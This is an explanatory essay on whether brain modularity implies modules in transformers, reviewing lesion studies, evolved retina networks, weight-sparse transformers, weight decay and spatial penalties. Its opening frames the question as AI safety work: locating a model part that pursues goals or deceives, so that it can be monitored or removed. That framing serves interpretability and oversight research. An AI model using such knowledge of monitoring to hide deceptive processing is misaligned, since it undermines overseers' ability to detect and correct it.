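# Does brain modularity predict modules in AI? The biological constraints that transformers lack

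## The argument from brains to AI modules

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that do different work and depend little on one another. Human brains are fairly modular. A patch of cortex on the underside of the brain responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, a set of areas mostly in the left hemisphere handles language, and a localized injury can impair one ability while leaving most others intact. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, take their name and some of their design from the brain, and some writers on AI safety expect the largest networks to develop similar divisions.

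1. Brains divide their functions among parts.
2. Large neural networks resemble brains in relevant ways. Both consist of a great many simple units, both spread information across those units, and both learn.
3. So large neural networks should also divide their functions among parts.
4. Researchers could then find the part responsible for a dangerous kind of thinking and monitor it or remove it.

The modules in question are emergent, meaning that they form during training without anyone designing them. Much of their appeal is that finding a module may be far easier than understanding it. Neuroscientists knew roughly where language sits in the brain long before they could explain how the brain produces a sentence. A safety team might likewise locate whatever part of a model pursues goals, or deceives, without being able to read its plans. The team could then set that part's connections to zero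 and retrain the rest to recover any useful abilities lost with it. In a more speculative version, developers deliberately train a model to misbehave in some limited way, so that the misbehaviour collects in one place and they can cut it out.

### The evidence from brains

Specialized brain regions are easy to find. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, located 14 of the most studied ones with 14 minutes of scanning per person, including regions that respond selectively to faces, places, written words, language and other people's thoughts. Almost every typical participant has them in about the same location. Scans show only that activity accompanies a task, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cautions, so injuries provide stronger evidence. Some people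 lose the ability to recognize faces after brain damage but still recognize objects well; *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* lists several such cases. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, compared 80 patients with localized lesions. The "multiple-demand" system is a set of frontal and parietal regions active in hard tasks of almost any kind. Damage to it was associated with a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (r = −0.30), but damage to the language system was not (r = 0.04). The pattern reversed for verbal fluency. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation and treat it as the best sign that two functions rely on separate machinery, though the correlations here are modest.

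Researchers disagree sharply about how much of the brain works this way. *The tip of the iceberg* (Noble, Curtiss and colleagues, 2024) argues that most brain areas serve several kinds of cognition, that different areas can support the same function, and that what an area does depends on the state of the network around it. *Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia* (Akkad, Hope and colleagues, 2023) found that damage to Broca's area, a classic language region, is associated with trouble in non-linguistic tasks too. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas in mice making a simple visual decision. Signals of the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, while signals of the visual stimulus appeared in fewer regions. There is also evidence for specialization.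 *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) searched the brains of 772 people for language-selective areas and found many outside the classic ones, but all of the areas together took up less than 5% of the grey matter. The argument about AI requires only that brains give some functions largely separate machinery, and that claim looks safe. But a network that resembled a brain in this respect would also have many abilities that aren't located in any single removable part.

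### What a transformer is, and the reply from distance

Most of today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers. In each layer an attention step lets a token draw information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on every token separately. The units of the feed-forward step are what researchers usually mean by a transformer's neurons. In the simplest version, they change a token's list x by adding

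Σᵢ vᵢ · f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, using weights wᵢ, and adds an offset bᵢ. It then applies a fixed "activation function" f (a common choice turns negative values into zero), multiplies the result by the weights vᵢ, and adds the products back to the list.

The weights start out random. During training the model sees a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A single number, the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in that direction:

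w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. Developers repeat this update over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training use other losses, such as rewards for solving problems, but the weights change in the same general way.

One reply to the argument from brains starts from the fact that this procedure does not use a neuron's location. In a brain, neurons that are close together can communicate faster and with fewer resources than neurons far apart. This could well lead neighbouring neurons to form modules, since a module needs few long connections. In a standard artificial layer, every neuron can receive all the outputs of the previous layer, and no connection is longer than any other. So brains may have modules for a reason that does not apply to transformers.

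Defenders of the argument can answer that brains and networks resemble each other in more than name. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, collect cases in which artificial networks came to match brains down to the behaviour of single neurons. For example, networks that learn to track their own position from their movements arrive at the same mechanism that biologists have found in the fly brain. But they also note that many kinds of network could in principle solve a given task in any number of ways, so the task alone cannot explain why a network arrives at the brain's solution. Two simple linear networks can compute the same function with quite different internal arrangements, but this freedom disappears once training penalizes large weights. A penalty unrelated to the task can thus determine how a network organizes itself, so it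 matters which constraints brains and transformers share.

### Three meanings of "modular"

The term "module" can mean different things, which need to be distinguished before asking what causes modules. One meaning is *specialization*, in which a set of units matters much more for one kind of task than for others, wherever the units lie. For example, suppose a network of eight neurons in a row recognizes faces and reads words. The odd-numbered neurons matter only for faces, and the even-numbered neurons only for words. If an experimenter ablates (silences) the odd-numbered neurons, the network can still read but no longer recognizes faces.

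Suppose also that every odd neuron connects to every other odd neuron, every even neuron to every other even one, and no connection crosses between the groups. Then the network has *structural modularity*, dense connections within groups and sparse ones between them. The standard score for this is Q, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)² ]

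L is the number of connections in the network, L_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the number of connection ends at neurons in that group. For a network with 12 connections, six inside each of two groups, Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5.

This network lacks *spatial clustering*, in which units with similar functions lie near one another, because every neuron's immediate neighbours do the other job. Rearranging the row as 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 makes the clustering perfect without changing the network's behaviour or its Q.

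Specialization can also exist without structural modularity. Suppose the neurons fire in matched pairs (2 always with 4, 6 with 8, and so on), and each neuron receives input from both members of every pair in the other group, with equal and opposite weights. The signals between the groups then cancel, so silencing the odd neurons still removes face recognition and nothing else. But all 28 possible connections now exist, Q for the two groups drops to about −0.07, and no other grouping of the neurons scores above zero. Conversely, a network made of two unconnected halves, each doing a share of both tasks, would have a high Q and no specialization.

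These separations also occur outside small examples. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes networks that learn a set of related tasks under a penalty on large weights. Groups of neurons specialize, but neurons with the same function are scattered at random across the layer. They gather in one place only when training also penalizes each connection for its length.

### When a missing constraint matters

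Here, a constraint is a penalty or limit on a network that is not part of the task it must solve. Brains face wiring cost, a penalty on the number, strength or length of connections. They must also run on little energy, grow as their genes direct, change their connections by rules that rely largely on local information, and take in experience moment by moment over a lifetime. A transformer in training faces none of these constraints in quite the same form.

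Whether brain modularity predicts modules in AI depends on why brains have modules. If wiring cost is the only reason, modular brains are evidence only about systems that also have wiring costs. If wiring cost is one of several causes, each sufficient on its own, the inference may still hold, because another cause, perhaps the variety of things a brain has to do, could also operate in transformers.

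Evidence from brains alone cannot easily separate these cases, because brains have all of the constraints at once. Comparing people does not help much either, because they differ too little. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the question directly in language models, starts from the observation that virtually every neurotypical human brain has the same broad modular organization. Suppose someone gives equal odds to four explanations of the brain's modules: a constraint that transformers lack alone produced them, features that brains share with transformers alone produced them, either would have been enough, or both were needed. All four predict a modular brain, but only the second and third predict a modular transformer, so this person should put the chance of modules in a transformer at one half. A thousand more brain scans confirming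 the modules would not change that. Pointing out that evolution and gradient descent are both optimizers adds little, because natural evolution produced distinct organs, while simulated evolution of small networks tends to produce tangled networks.

Artificial networks make it possible to vary one constraint at a time. For each constraint, three tests are useful:

1. Does adding the constraint to an artificial network create modules, and of which kind?
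2. Do modules appear without it?
3. Does the training of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, contain a counterpart?

If adding a constraint to a network creates modules, that constraint is a possible cause of the brain's modules, though perhaps not the actual one. Finding modules in networks that lack the constraint helps the argument more, because it shows that the constraint is not necessary. If modules appear only under the constraint, the argument depends heavily on whether frontier training contains something that works like it. These comparisons must all concern the same kind of module. For example, a distance penalty that produces spatial clustering would be little evidence that specialization depends on distance, and removing an unwanted ability mainly requires specialization.

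### Symmetries, and the details that break them

Whittington and Dorrell offer a theory of which constraints should matter. It is based on a network's symmetries, which are the ways one can change the network without changing what it computes. As long as a symmetry holds, the task does not favor any of the equivalent arrangements over the others during training.

Permutation symmetry means that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. This holds because the feed-forward formula above sums the neurons' contributions, and the order of a sum makes no difference. Two neurons in a transformer layer are therefore neighbours only in the order they are listed.

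Scale symmetry means that the strength of a neuron's activity can change without changing the network's output. For example, if the activation function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights makes the neuron twice as active but gives the same result.

Rotational symmetry means that a network can spread the same information over different combinations of neurons. For example, two neurons could hold the quantities a and b separately, or they could hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, from which the next layer can recover a and b without loss. In the second case, neither neuron represents a or b alone. The list of numbers that represents a token in a transformer has this symmetry, apart from some details of how layers normalize it. The feed-forward neurons have much less of it because the activation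 function acts on each neuron separately.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on 11 cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks that require unrelated computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose units can only output positive values, 74% of the units specialized in one of the two tasks. Silencing each task's units mainly impaired that task, a double dissociation that scored 0.59 on the researchers' index. In networks whose units can output positive or negative values, silencing individual units gave a score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when the researchers found a rotation of the same activity that separated the tasks and silenced the resulting combinations of neurons,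 and to 0.47 when they allowed a wider class of transformations. Neurons in this second kind of network show mixed selectivity, meaning that each can respond to several variables at once, but part of the network's processing for each task can still be switched off separately by silencing the right combinations of neurons. Saha and colleagues report similar separations in vision and language models.

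The positive-only units specialized, as Whittington and Dorrell would predict. In their account, simple biological facts break each symmetry. Firing and strong connections use energy, so a neuron's scale is no longer arbitrary. Firing rates also cannot fall below zero, which together with the energy use breaks rotational symmetry. Their example has two neurons coding for two variables. Suppose the variables, a and b, vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one variable, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid negative rates, and the pair fires at an average total rate of 2. If the neurons instead carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each mixture can fall to −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2 and the average total is about 2.83. Giving each variable its own neuron therefore uses less energy. But if a and b never take extreme values at the same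 time, so that |a| + |b| never exceeds 1, the mixtures need a total of only 1.41, and mixing uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell accordingly expect specialized neurons only where the range of inputs is sufficiently "square", meaning that it includes combinations of extreme values.

Permutation symmetry breaks when neurons differ in type or in how much space and energy their connections use. Long connections use more of both, so it is efficient to put neurons that work together side by side. Genes also produce distinct cell types, such as neurons that excite others and neurons that inhibit them. But Whittington and Dorrell suspect that some of the modularity that looks genetic would emerge anyway, from the pressure to save energy and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative.

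If this is right, spatial clustering in brains needs a constraint that treats neurons differently from one another, and a transformer's training loss normally contains no such constraint. Specialization has a weaker requirement, since constraints that treat every neuron alike can produce it. Transformers may already meet part of this requirement, because many activation functions keep outputs at or just below zero for negative inputs, although the gated versions in some recent models allow outputs of either sign.

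Whittington and Dorrell guess that ion channels, spikes, dendrites, glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), oscillations and plasticity rules, by which connections between neurons change strength, do little in most known cases to determine which algorithm a brain uses. They suggest that cortical layers and neurotransmitters affect how the brain carries out an algorithm, not which algorithm it uses. If they are right, anyone comparing brains with AI would have fewer biological constraints to consider. Their guess about plasticity deserves some caution, though, because they deliberately set aside how connections learn and focus on how the finished network operates. Elsewhere in the paper, they also count local learning as a constraint on the brain, because it makes exact backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in artificial networks, implausible there.

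They present the thesis as a bet and describe it as "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing what a part of the brain computes and by what algorithm. Most of their support comes from areas such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers have reasonable candidates for both. They say a precise account is still missing for domains including vision and language, and most transformers are trained mostly on language.

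## Penalties on connections

Some AI safety researchers are puzzled that simulated evolution, unlike natural evolution, mostly produces tangled networks, and that trained neural networks have often looked just as tangled. If the difference comes from something in nature that the simulations lack, identifying it would help predict whether AI systems will have modules.

One popular explanation for modularity is that natural environments change piece by piece. If an animal meets new food on familiar ground, it helps if its digestion can change without its legs changing too. Simulated evolution has produced modular networks when experimenters repeatedly switched the goal to another made of the same subproblems. However, a 2022 attempt to replicate the best-known of these results failed, though that finding is tentative.

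Another explanation for modularity is wiring cost. A network that has to limit its connections will lose those that contribute least. If a task has parts that hardly depend on each other, many of the lost connections will be between units that handle different parts. Wiring cost probably can't explain all the modularity in biology, since it is unclear whether signalling molecules in a bacterium have a comparable cost, but it is a much more plausible explanation for brains. Penalties that grow with distance also affect where units end up, but the simpler question is whether penalizing connections divides a network into modules at all.

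### Evolving networks that pay for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the second answer with an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. A network had to report whether both sides contained an object, and its performance was the percentage of all 256 possible patterns that it answered correctly. The task is easy to divide, because some neurons can check the left side, others can check the right, and one more can combine the two answers.

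Each run began with random networks. High-scoring networks left more copies, mutations randomly added or removed connections or changed their strengths, and the cycle repeated for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended on performance alone. In another 50 it also favoured cheap networks, though cost entered the comparison only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more. The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths ℓ of its connections,

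C = Σ ℓ²

with the inputs and output fixed in place and every other neuron put wherever it made this sum smallest.

The penalty on connections more than doubled structural modularity. The best networks had a median Q of 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. When Clune and colleagues split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q, the groups also matched the task more often with the penalty. The left and right inputs fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with it and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the penalty, and none without it, the network contained one neuron that perfectly computed the answer to the left-hand question and another that did the same for the right. This is also some evidence of specialization, though it concerns what the neurons compute rather than the effect of silencing them.

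A flat penalty on every connection had much the same effect as the penalty based on length. So did the length-based penalty when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the inputs (Q = 0.35), which suggests that position doesn't explain the effect. Selecting for a random number as the second objective did not make the networks more modular. Neither did making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one, which also failed to reduce the number of connections. Selection apparently has to favor networks with fewer or shorter connections for modularity to increase.

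The modular networks also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the question from whether *both* sides contained an object to whether *either* did. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections, and still had it, needed a median of 3 generations to solve the new task, against 65 for networks without it. When the change was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The penalty did not reduce performance. The median network with the penalty reached a perfect score, while the median network without it scored 98%.

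Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance at almost every combination, including many with high connection costs and little modularity. If a population already performs well with such networks, selection for performance alone won't push it toward modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, nearly all are modular.

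Part of the link between fewer connections and higher modularity has nothing to do with solving a task. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, generated 20,000 random networks for every possible number of connections and never tested them on anything. Those with few connections still tended to be modular. When Clune and colleagues used a retina task that needs information from all eight pixels at once, a penalty on connections still raised modularity, though not as much. A rise in the modularity score Q is therefore weak evidence that different parts of a network do separate jobs.

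Mengistu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which selection penalised both connections and modularity. The task was a nested logic problem containing several smaller problems. The resulting networks had modularity (Q) scores as low as those of networks selected for performance alone, but they contained neurons that solved significantly more of the smaller problems. A penalty on connections can therefore apparently encourage a division of labour even when the wiring is not very modular.

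These experiments differ from training a transformer in several ways. The retina networks had at most 23 neurons, counting inputs and output. The experimenters chose a task with two obvious halves, and predicting text has no such obvious division. The networks also evolved by mutation, which can delete a connection outright, whereas gradient descent changes weights by small amounts and has no particular tendency to leave one at exactly zero. The whole-number weights seem not to matter, since the results were similar with real numbers. Earlier work gives another reason for caution. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which networks that learned by adjusting their weights became more modular under pressure for short connections, but a later researcher could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

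### When divided wiring does not divide the work

Even if gradient training produced a high Q, the network might not divide its work between modules. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* by building the modular structure in by hand and measuring whether the modules specialized. Their network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module is fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exist. Each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

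The Q of this network follows from p. If a module has n neurons, there are n² connections inside each module and pn² in each direction between them. The share inside modules is 2n² / (2n² + 2pn²), or 1/(1 + p). By chance it would be one half, because each module has half of all the connection ends. Subtracting gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every cross-connection exists and approaches 0.5 as they disappear. With 10% of them present, Q = 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41, which is close to the score of the evolved retina networks. But 10% of the 625 possible connections in each direction is about 62, and the job needs only one bit.

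Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** they trained a separate network to read each digit from the activity of one module.
- **Ablation:** they trained a reader on both modules together, then silenced one module and measured how much worse the reader became at each digit.
- **Correlation:** they checked whether a module's activity was more alike for inputs that shared a particular digit.

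Each method gives a score M(m, k) for the link between module m and digit k, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The specialization of the whole network is then

F = ½ · | [M(1,1) − M(1,2)] − [M(2,1) − M(2,2)] |

F is 1 when each module carries information only about its own digit, and it falls to 0.1 when each carries perfect information about its own digit but also scores 0.9 for the other.

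All three measures showed only weak specialization even at Q scores above 0.4, and rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. Q is a poor guide here, probably because it exceeds 0.4 whenever p is below about 0.11, a range that runs from 69 cross-connections in each direction down to one. Networks with nearly the same Q scores can therefore differ enormously in how much information passes between their modules.

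Specialization did appear under some conditions, one of which was that the parts of the task had to be separable. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, so that knowing one revealed much about the other, specialization largely failed to develop. It became stronger when the two modules were given letters from different sets, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

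Resources also had to be scarce for modules to specialize, but which resource mattered depended on the design. The number of cross-connections was decisive when each module saw only its own digit. If both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, and the modules specialized only when they were too small for either to recognize both digits alone. Within a single trial, modules with many cross-connections started out specialized but lost much of that specialization as soon as they exchanged signals.

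These results are compatible with the retina experiments, in which selection kept removing connections that the task did not need. Béna and Goodman's training could freely use whatever cross-connections they had left in place. Their measures also cover only the two modules they built, so they would miss a specialized group of neurons spread across both. Still, the experiment shows that a moderately high Q does not guarantee specialization, even on a task designed to suit it.

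Scarcity is harder to define for a large language model. Such a model has vastly more neurons than these toy networks, which might remove the pressure to specialize, but it also has vastly more to learn and could still be short of neurons relative to its training data.

### Transformers with most connections removed

Transformers now provide more direct evidence. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code under a hard limit on the number of connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit usually tightened over the first half of training, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point in the network, which put another unusual pressure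 on the models.

The test consisted of 20 simple choices in code, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, an algorithm looked for a small set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task when all other units were frozen at their average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers which kind it is, and an attention step carries this information to the end of the string. Removing the circuits while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance on the tasks.

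Small circuits are a step towards specialization, but establishing it would also require showing that other abilities survive when the circuit is removed. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits have the same meaning across all of the training text, but that others take part in several tasks, though less than in ordinary models. The circuits are also not structurally separate from the rest of the network. The four main components for closing strings have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. A circuit that tracks nested lists has six main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model.

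The circuits may also misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but then tried the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it contained a man's name and with "when" if it contained a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for choosing the correct pronoun. No ordinary training text would teach a model the nonsense rule, so the search must partly have built the circuit by choosing what to freeze. In other cases, a unit's role in the isolated circuit differed from its role in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the search method and does not conclude that training with few connections is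 misguided.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text and keep working on new text.

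By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule. The fairest comparison is between two models from Drori with the same design and training text, where the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary transformer trained on more varied text, it was 0.4%.

The rules could be surprisingly narrow. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine incoming connections handle different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. But because the method does not depend on finding a circuit first, it supports the view that limiting connections makes individual parts of a transformer more specialized. It provides little evidence about larger divisions,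 such as one between language and reasoning.

For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made its circuits smaller but, unlike in the retina experiments, also made its predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its circuits shrank and it predicted code better, presumably because more possible connections were available during training.

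Even so, they estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Nobody has yet observed how such a limit affects a model as capable as a current chatbot.

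### Does weight decay charge for connections?

Large language models do commonly train under a milder pressure on their weights. Weight decay shrinks each weight by a small proportion at every step. In the simplest case the update becomes

w ← w − η · (∂L/∂w + λw)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. This is equivalent to adding (λ/2) · Σ w² to the loss, and it looks like a connection cost, since strong connections now have a price.

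The effect of a connection penalty depends on how the penalty scales with connection strength. A neuron can receive the same signal through one connection of weight 1 or through ten connections of weight 0.1. If the penalty is a fixed amount per connection, the second arrangement incurs ten times the penalty of the first. If it is proportional to the weight, the two penalties are equal. If it is proportional to the squared weight, as in weight decay, the second arrangement incurs a tenth of the penalty, because 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay therefore encourages a neuron to spread its inputs over many weak connections, which is nearly the opposite of what the fixed penalty did in the retina experiments. The pressure to shrink a weight also fades as the weight approaches zero, so a useless connection keeps weakening but never quite disappears.

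This changes somewhat when a whole neuron has scale symmetry, so that only the product of its input and output weights matters. The penalty for passing on a signal of strength s is smallest when both weights are √s, which makes the sum of their squares 2s. One neuron of strength 4 then has the same penalty as four neurons of strength 1, so spreading a signal over several neurons leaves the penalty unchanged. Spreading it among the inputs to any one neuron still lowers the penalty.

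With AdamW, a popular optimizer for language models, the resemblance to a connection cost may be weaker still. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) studied an idealized case in which every update uses all the training data. They proved that, under fairly general conditions on the step size, if training settles, it does so at a point that fits a different kind of limit, a cap of 1/λ on the size of every weight. With a typical λ of 0.1, no weight could exceed 10 in size. Connections with weights below the cap incur no penalty, however many there are. Real training uses small batches of data and stops before it has fully settled, so the result indicates the kind of pressure AdamW applies but does not describe it exactly. Gao and colleagues trained their models with a λ of 0.1 and still needed a separate rule to set weights to zero, which is consistent with this result.

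Experiments with small networks give similarly mixed results. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and divided each network's neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they compared the total weight of its connections to neurons outside the group with the total weight of all its neurons' connections. They also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. This comparison matters because a few strong weights among many weak ones can make a network look clustered by accident.

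In simple layered networks, penalties on squared or absolute weights made the groups more distinct than they were without penalties, but less distinct relative to the shuffled copies. The penalties apparently changed the weights' sizes more than their arrangement. In small convolutional networks, which scan an image with repeated filters, the penalty on squared weights improved both scores, but only before the researchers pruned the network by removing its weakest connections. The effect of an ordinary weight penalty on structure seems to depend on the type of network and whether it has been pruned. A penalty aimed directly at making the groups separable worked much more consistently in a small network, with little loss of accuracy.

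The task also affected clustering. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to take two images side by side and give the last digit of the sum of their classes. Others saw two images of the same class and had to name it. Processing each image separately is more useful for the first task, and the networks trained on it were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than those trained on the second. This agrees with what Béna and Goodman found about separable inputs.

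Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by what they do instead of how they connect, and found that weight penalties had fairly modest effects on modularity. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training and does not penalize connections, increased modularity dramatically. Filan and colleagues also found that dropout had a clear effect on the wiring. These results are rather surprising, because *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) gives a good reason to expect dropout to reduce modularity, which is that a neuron that cannot rely on any particular input should draw on many.

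Weight decay may still matter to specialization, which appeared under a penalty on large weights in the networks that IAIFI describes. But developers choose its strength for other reasons, mainly how well and how quickly the model learns. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that strong decay (λ = 0.5) was best in short runs and moderate decay (λ = 0.1) in longer ones.

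In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), ordinary language models with a billion weights learned faster without weight decay when they saw each text only once, but did far worse without it when they saw the same text 96 times. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger decay lets a model gain more from later training and makes categories easier to tell apart with a simple weighted sum of the model's activity. That sum can draw on any number of units, however, so the information need not be held in separate units.

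Frontier developers publish little about their exact methods. The training methods that researchers describe openly penalize bad predictions and, mildly, large weights. Their loss functions don't penalize the number of connections or links between groups of neurons that have little to do with each other. Developers' efforts to save computation and communication may still restrict connections in other ways.

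As a result, a model's weights may be a poor guide to which of its parts work together. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for interpretability research, describes "interference weights", which are strong links between components that never interact on real data. They arise because many components have to pass information through the same limited list of numbers, and they can be useless or even harmful to the model. A penalty on connections would tend to remove them. Without one, two parts of a model could do separate jobs despite strong weights between them, so a low Q in a frontier model would not rule out specialization.

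## Position in space

In the retina experiments of Clune and colleagues, a flat penalty on every connection worked about as well as a penalty based on length. In brains, the penalty depends on length, because doubling the length of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, doubles its volume and makes its signals arrive later. Signals in thin axons without insulation travel at roughly a metre per second or less, so they need about a millisecond to reach a neuron one millimetre away and about a tenth of a second to cover ten centimetres. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's diameter quadruples its volume.

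Brains keep most of their wiring short, though not as short as possible. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearby regions are more likely to share a pathway than distant ones. But a network that only minimized its wiring would tend towards a lattice, in which units connect to just their nearest neighbours. Real brains also have a minority of long connections and some heavily connected hubs, which help distant systems communicate.

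The lattice is also a warning about the modularity score Q. Take a ring of 100 neurons, each connected only to the neuron on either side, and cut it into ten stretches of ten. Each stretch contains 9 of the 100 connections and 20 of the 200 connection ends, so

Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 0.8

This score is nearly twice the median for the evolved retina networks. But the cuts are arbitrary, since moving all of them three places along the ring gives the same score. A penalty on distance can therefore raise Q even in a network whose parts all do the same thing.

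### Why parts specialize and why like parts sit together

Why cells specialize and why similar cells sit together are separate questions. The inside of a cell is roughly one well-mixed fluid. If one chemical process works best in a salty fluid and another in a less salty one, a cell that runs both will do at least one of them badly. That is a reason to have two kinds of cell, wherever they are in the body. White blood cells, for example, are highly specialized and travel all over the body. Explaining why liver cells sit together requires something that depends on location, such as a shared blood supply.

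It is less clear whether artificial neurons face such conflicts. Small networks are often fully connected and still reach a low loss, so perhaps one set of units can do several jobs well at once.

Distance could in principle explain both why specialists form and where they are. Suppose images enter a network at one end and sounds at the other. A neuron that handles both needs at least one long connection, but two neurons that each handle one type of input can sit near where it enters and avoid long connections. A penalty on connection length would then favour specialists. If this effect is important, networks without the penalty should have fewer or weaker specialists. If distance affects only location, they should have much the same specialists, but scattered across the network.

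### Distance in a transformer

A standard transformer has no lengths to penalize. Suppose a token's list holds three numbers, in positions 1, 2 and 3, and a feed-forward layer has three neurons in matching positions. Neuron A, in position 1, reads the third number and adds its output to that number. Neuron B, in position 2, does the same with the first number, and neuron C, in position 3, with the second. If length is the difference between positions, A's two connections each have length 2 and the other four each have length 1, for a total of 8.

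Listing the neurons in the order B, C, A puts each one opposite the number it works on and makes the total length 0. Because of permutation symmetry, the model still computes exactly what it did before, so its training loss is the same for both orders. The chips that run the model are physically separated, but the loss contains no term for those distances either. Distance affects training only when a designer gives each unit coordinates and adds a penalty that depends on them.

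### Recurrent networks with coordinates

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, did this with small recurrent networks. A later study from an overlapping group, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describes the set-up in detail. The network has 100 neurons, evenly spaced in a box of 5 by 5 by 4. It sees a goal in one of the corners of a small grid for 20 time steps, waits 10 steps with the goal hidden, and then sees two options for another 20 steps. It must pick the option closer to the goal. Training minimizes

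L = L_task + γ · Σ |Wᵢⱼ · Dᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ|

Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between neurons i and j, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cᵢⱼ, the "communicability", measures how easily signals pass between the two neurons along all routes, including indirect ones. A strong connection is therefore penalized most when it is long and joins neurons that already communicate easily.

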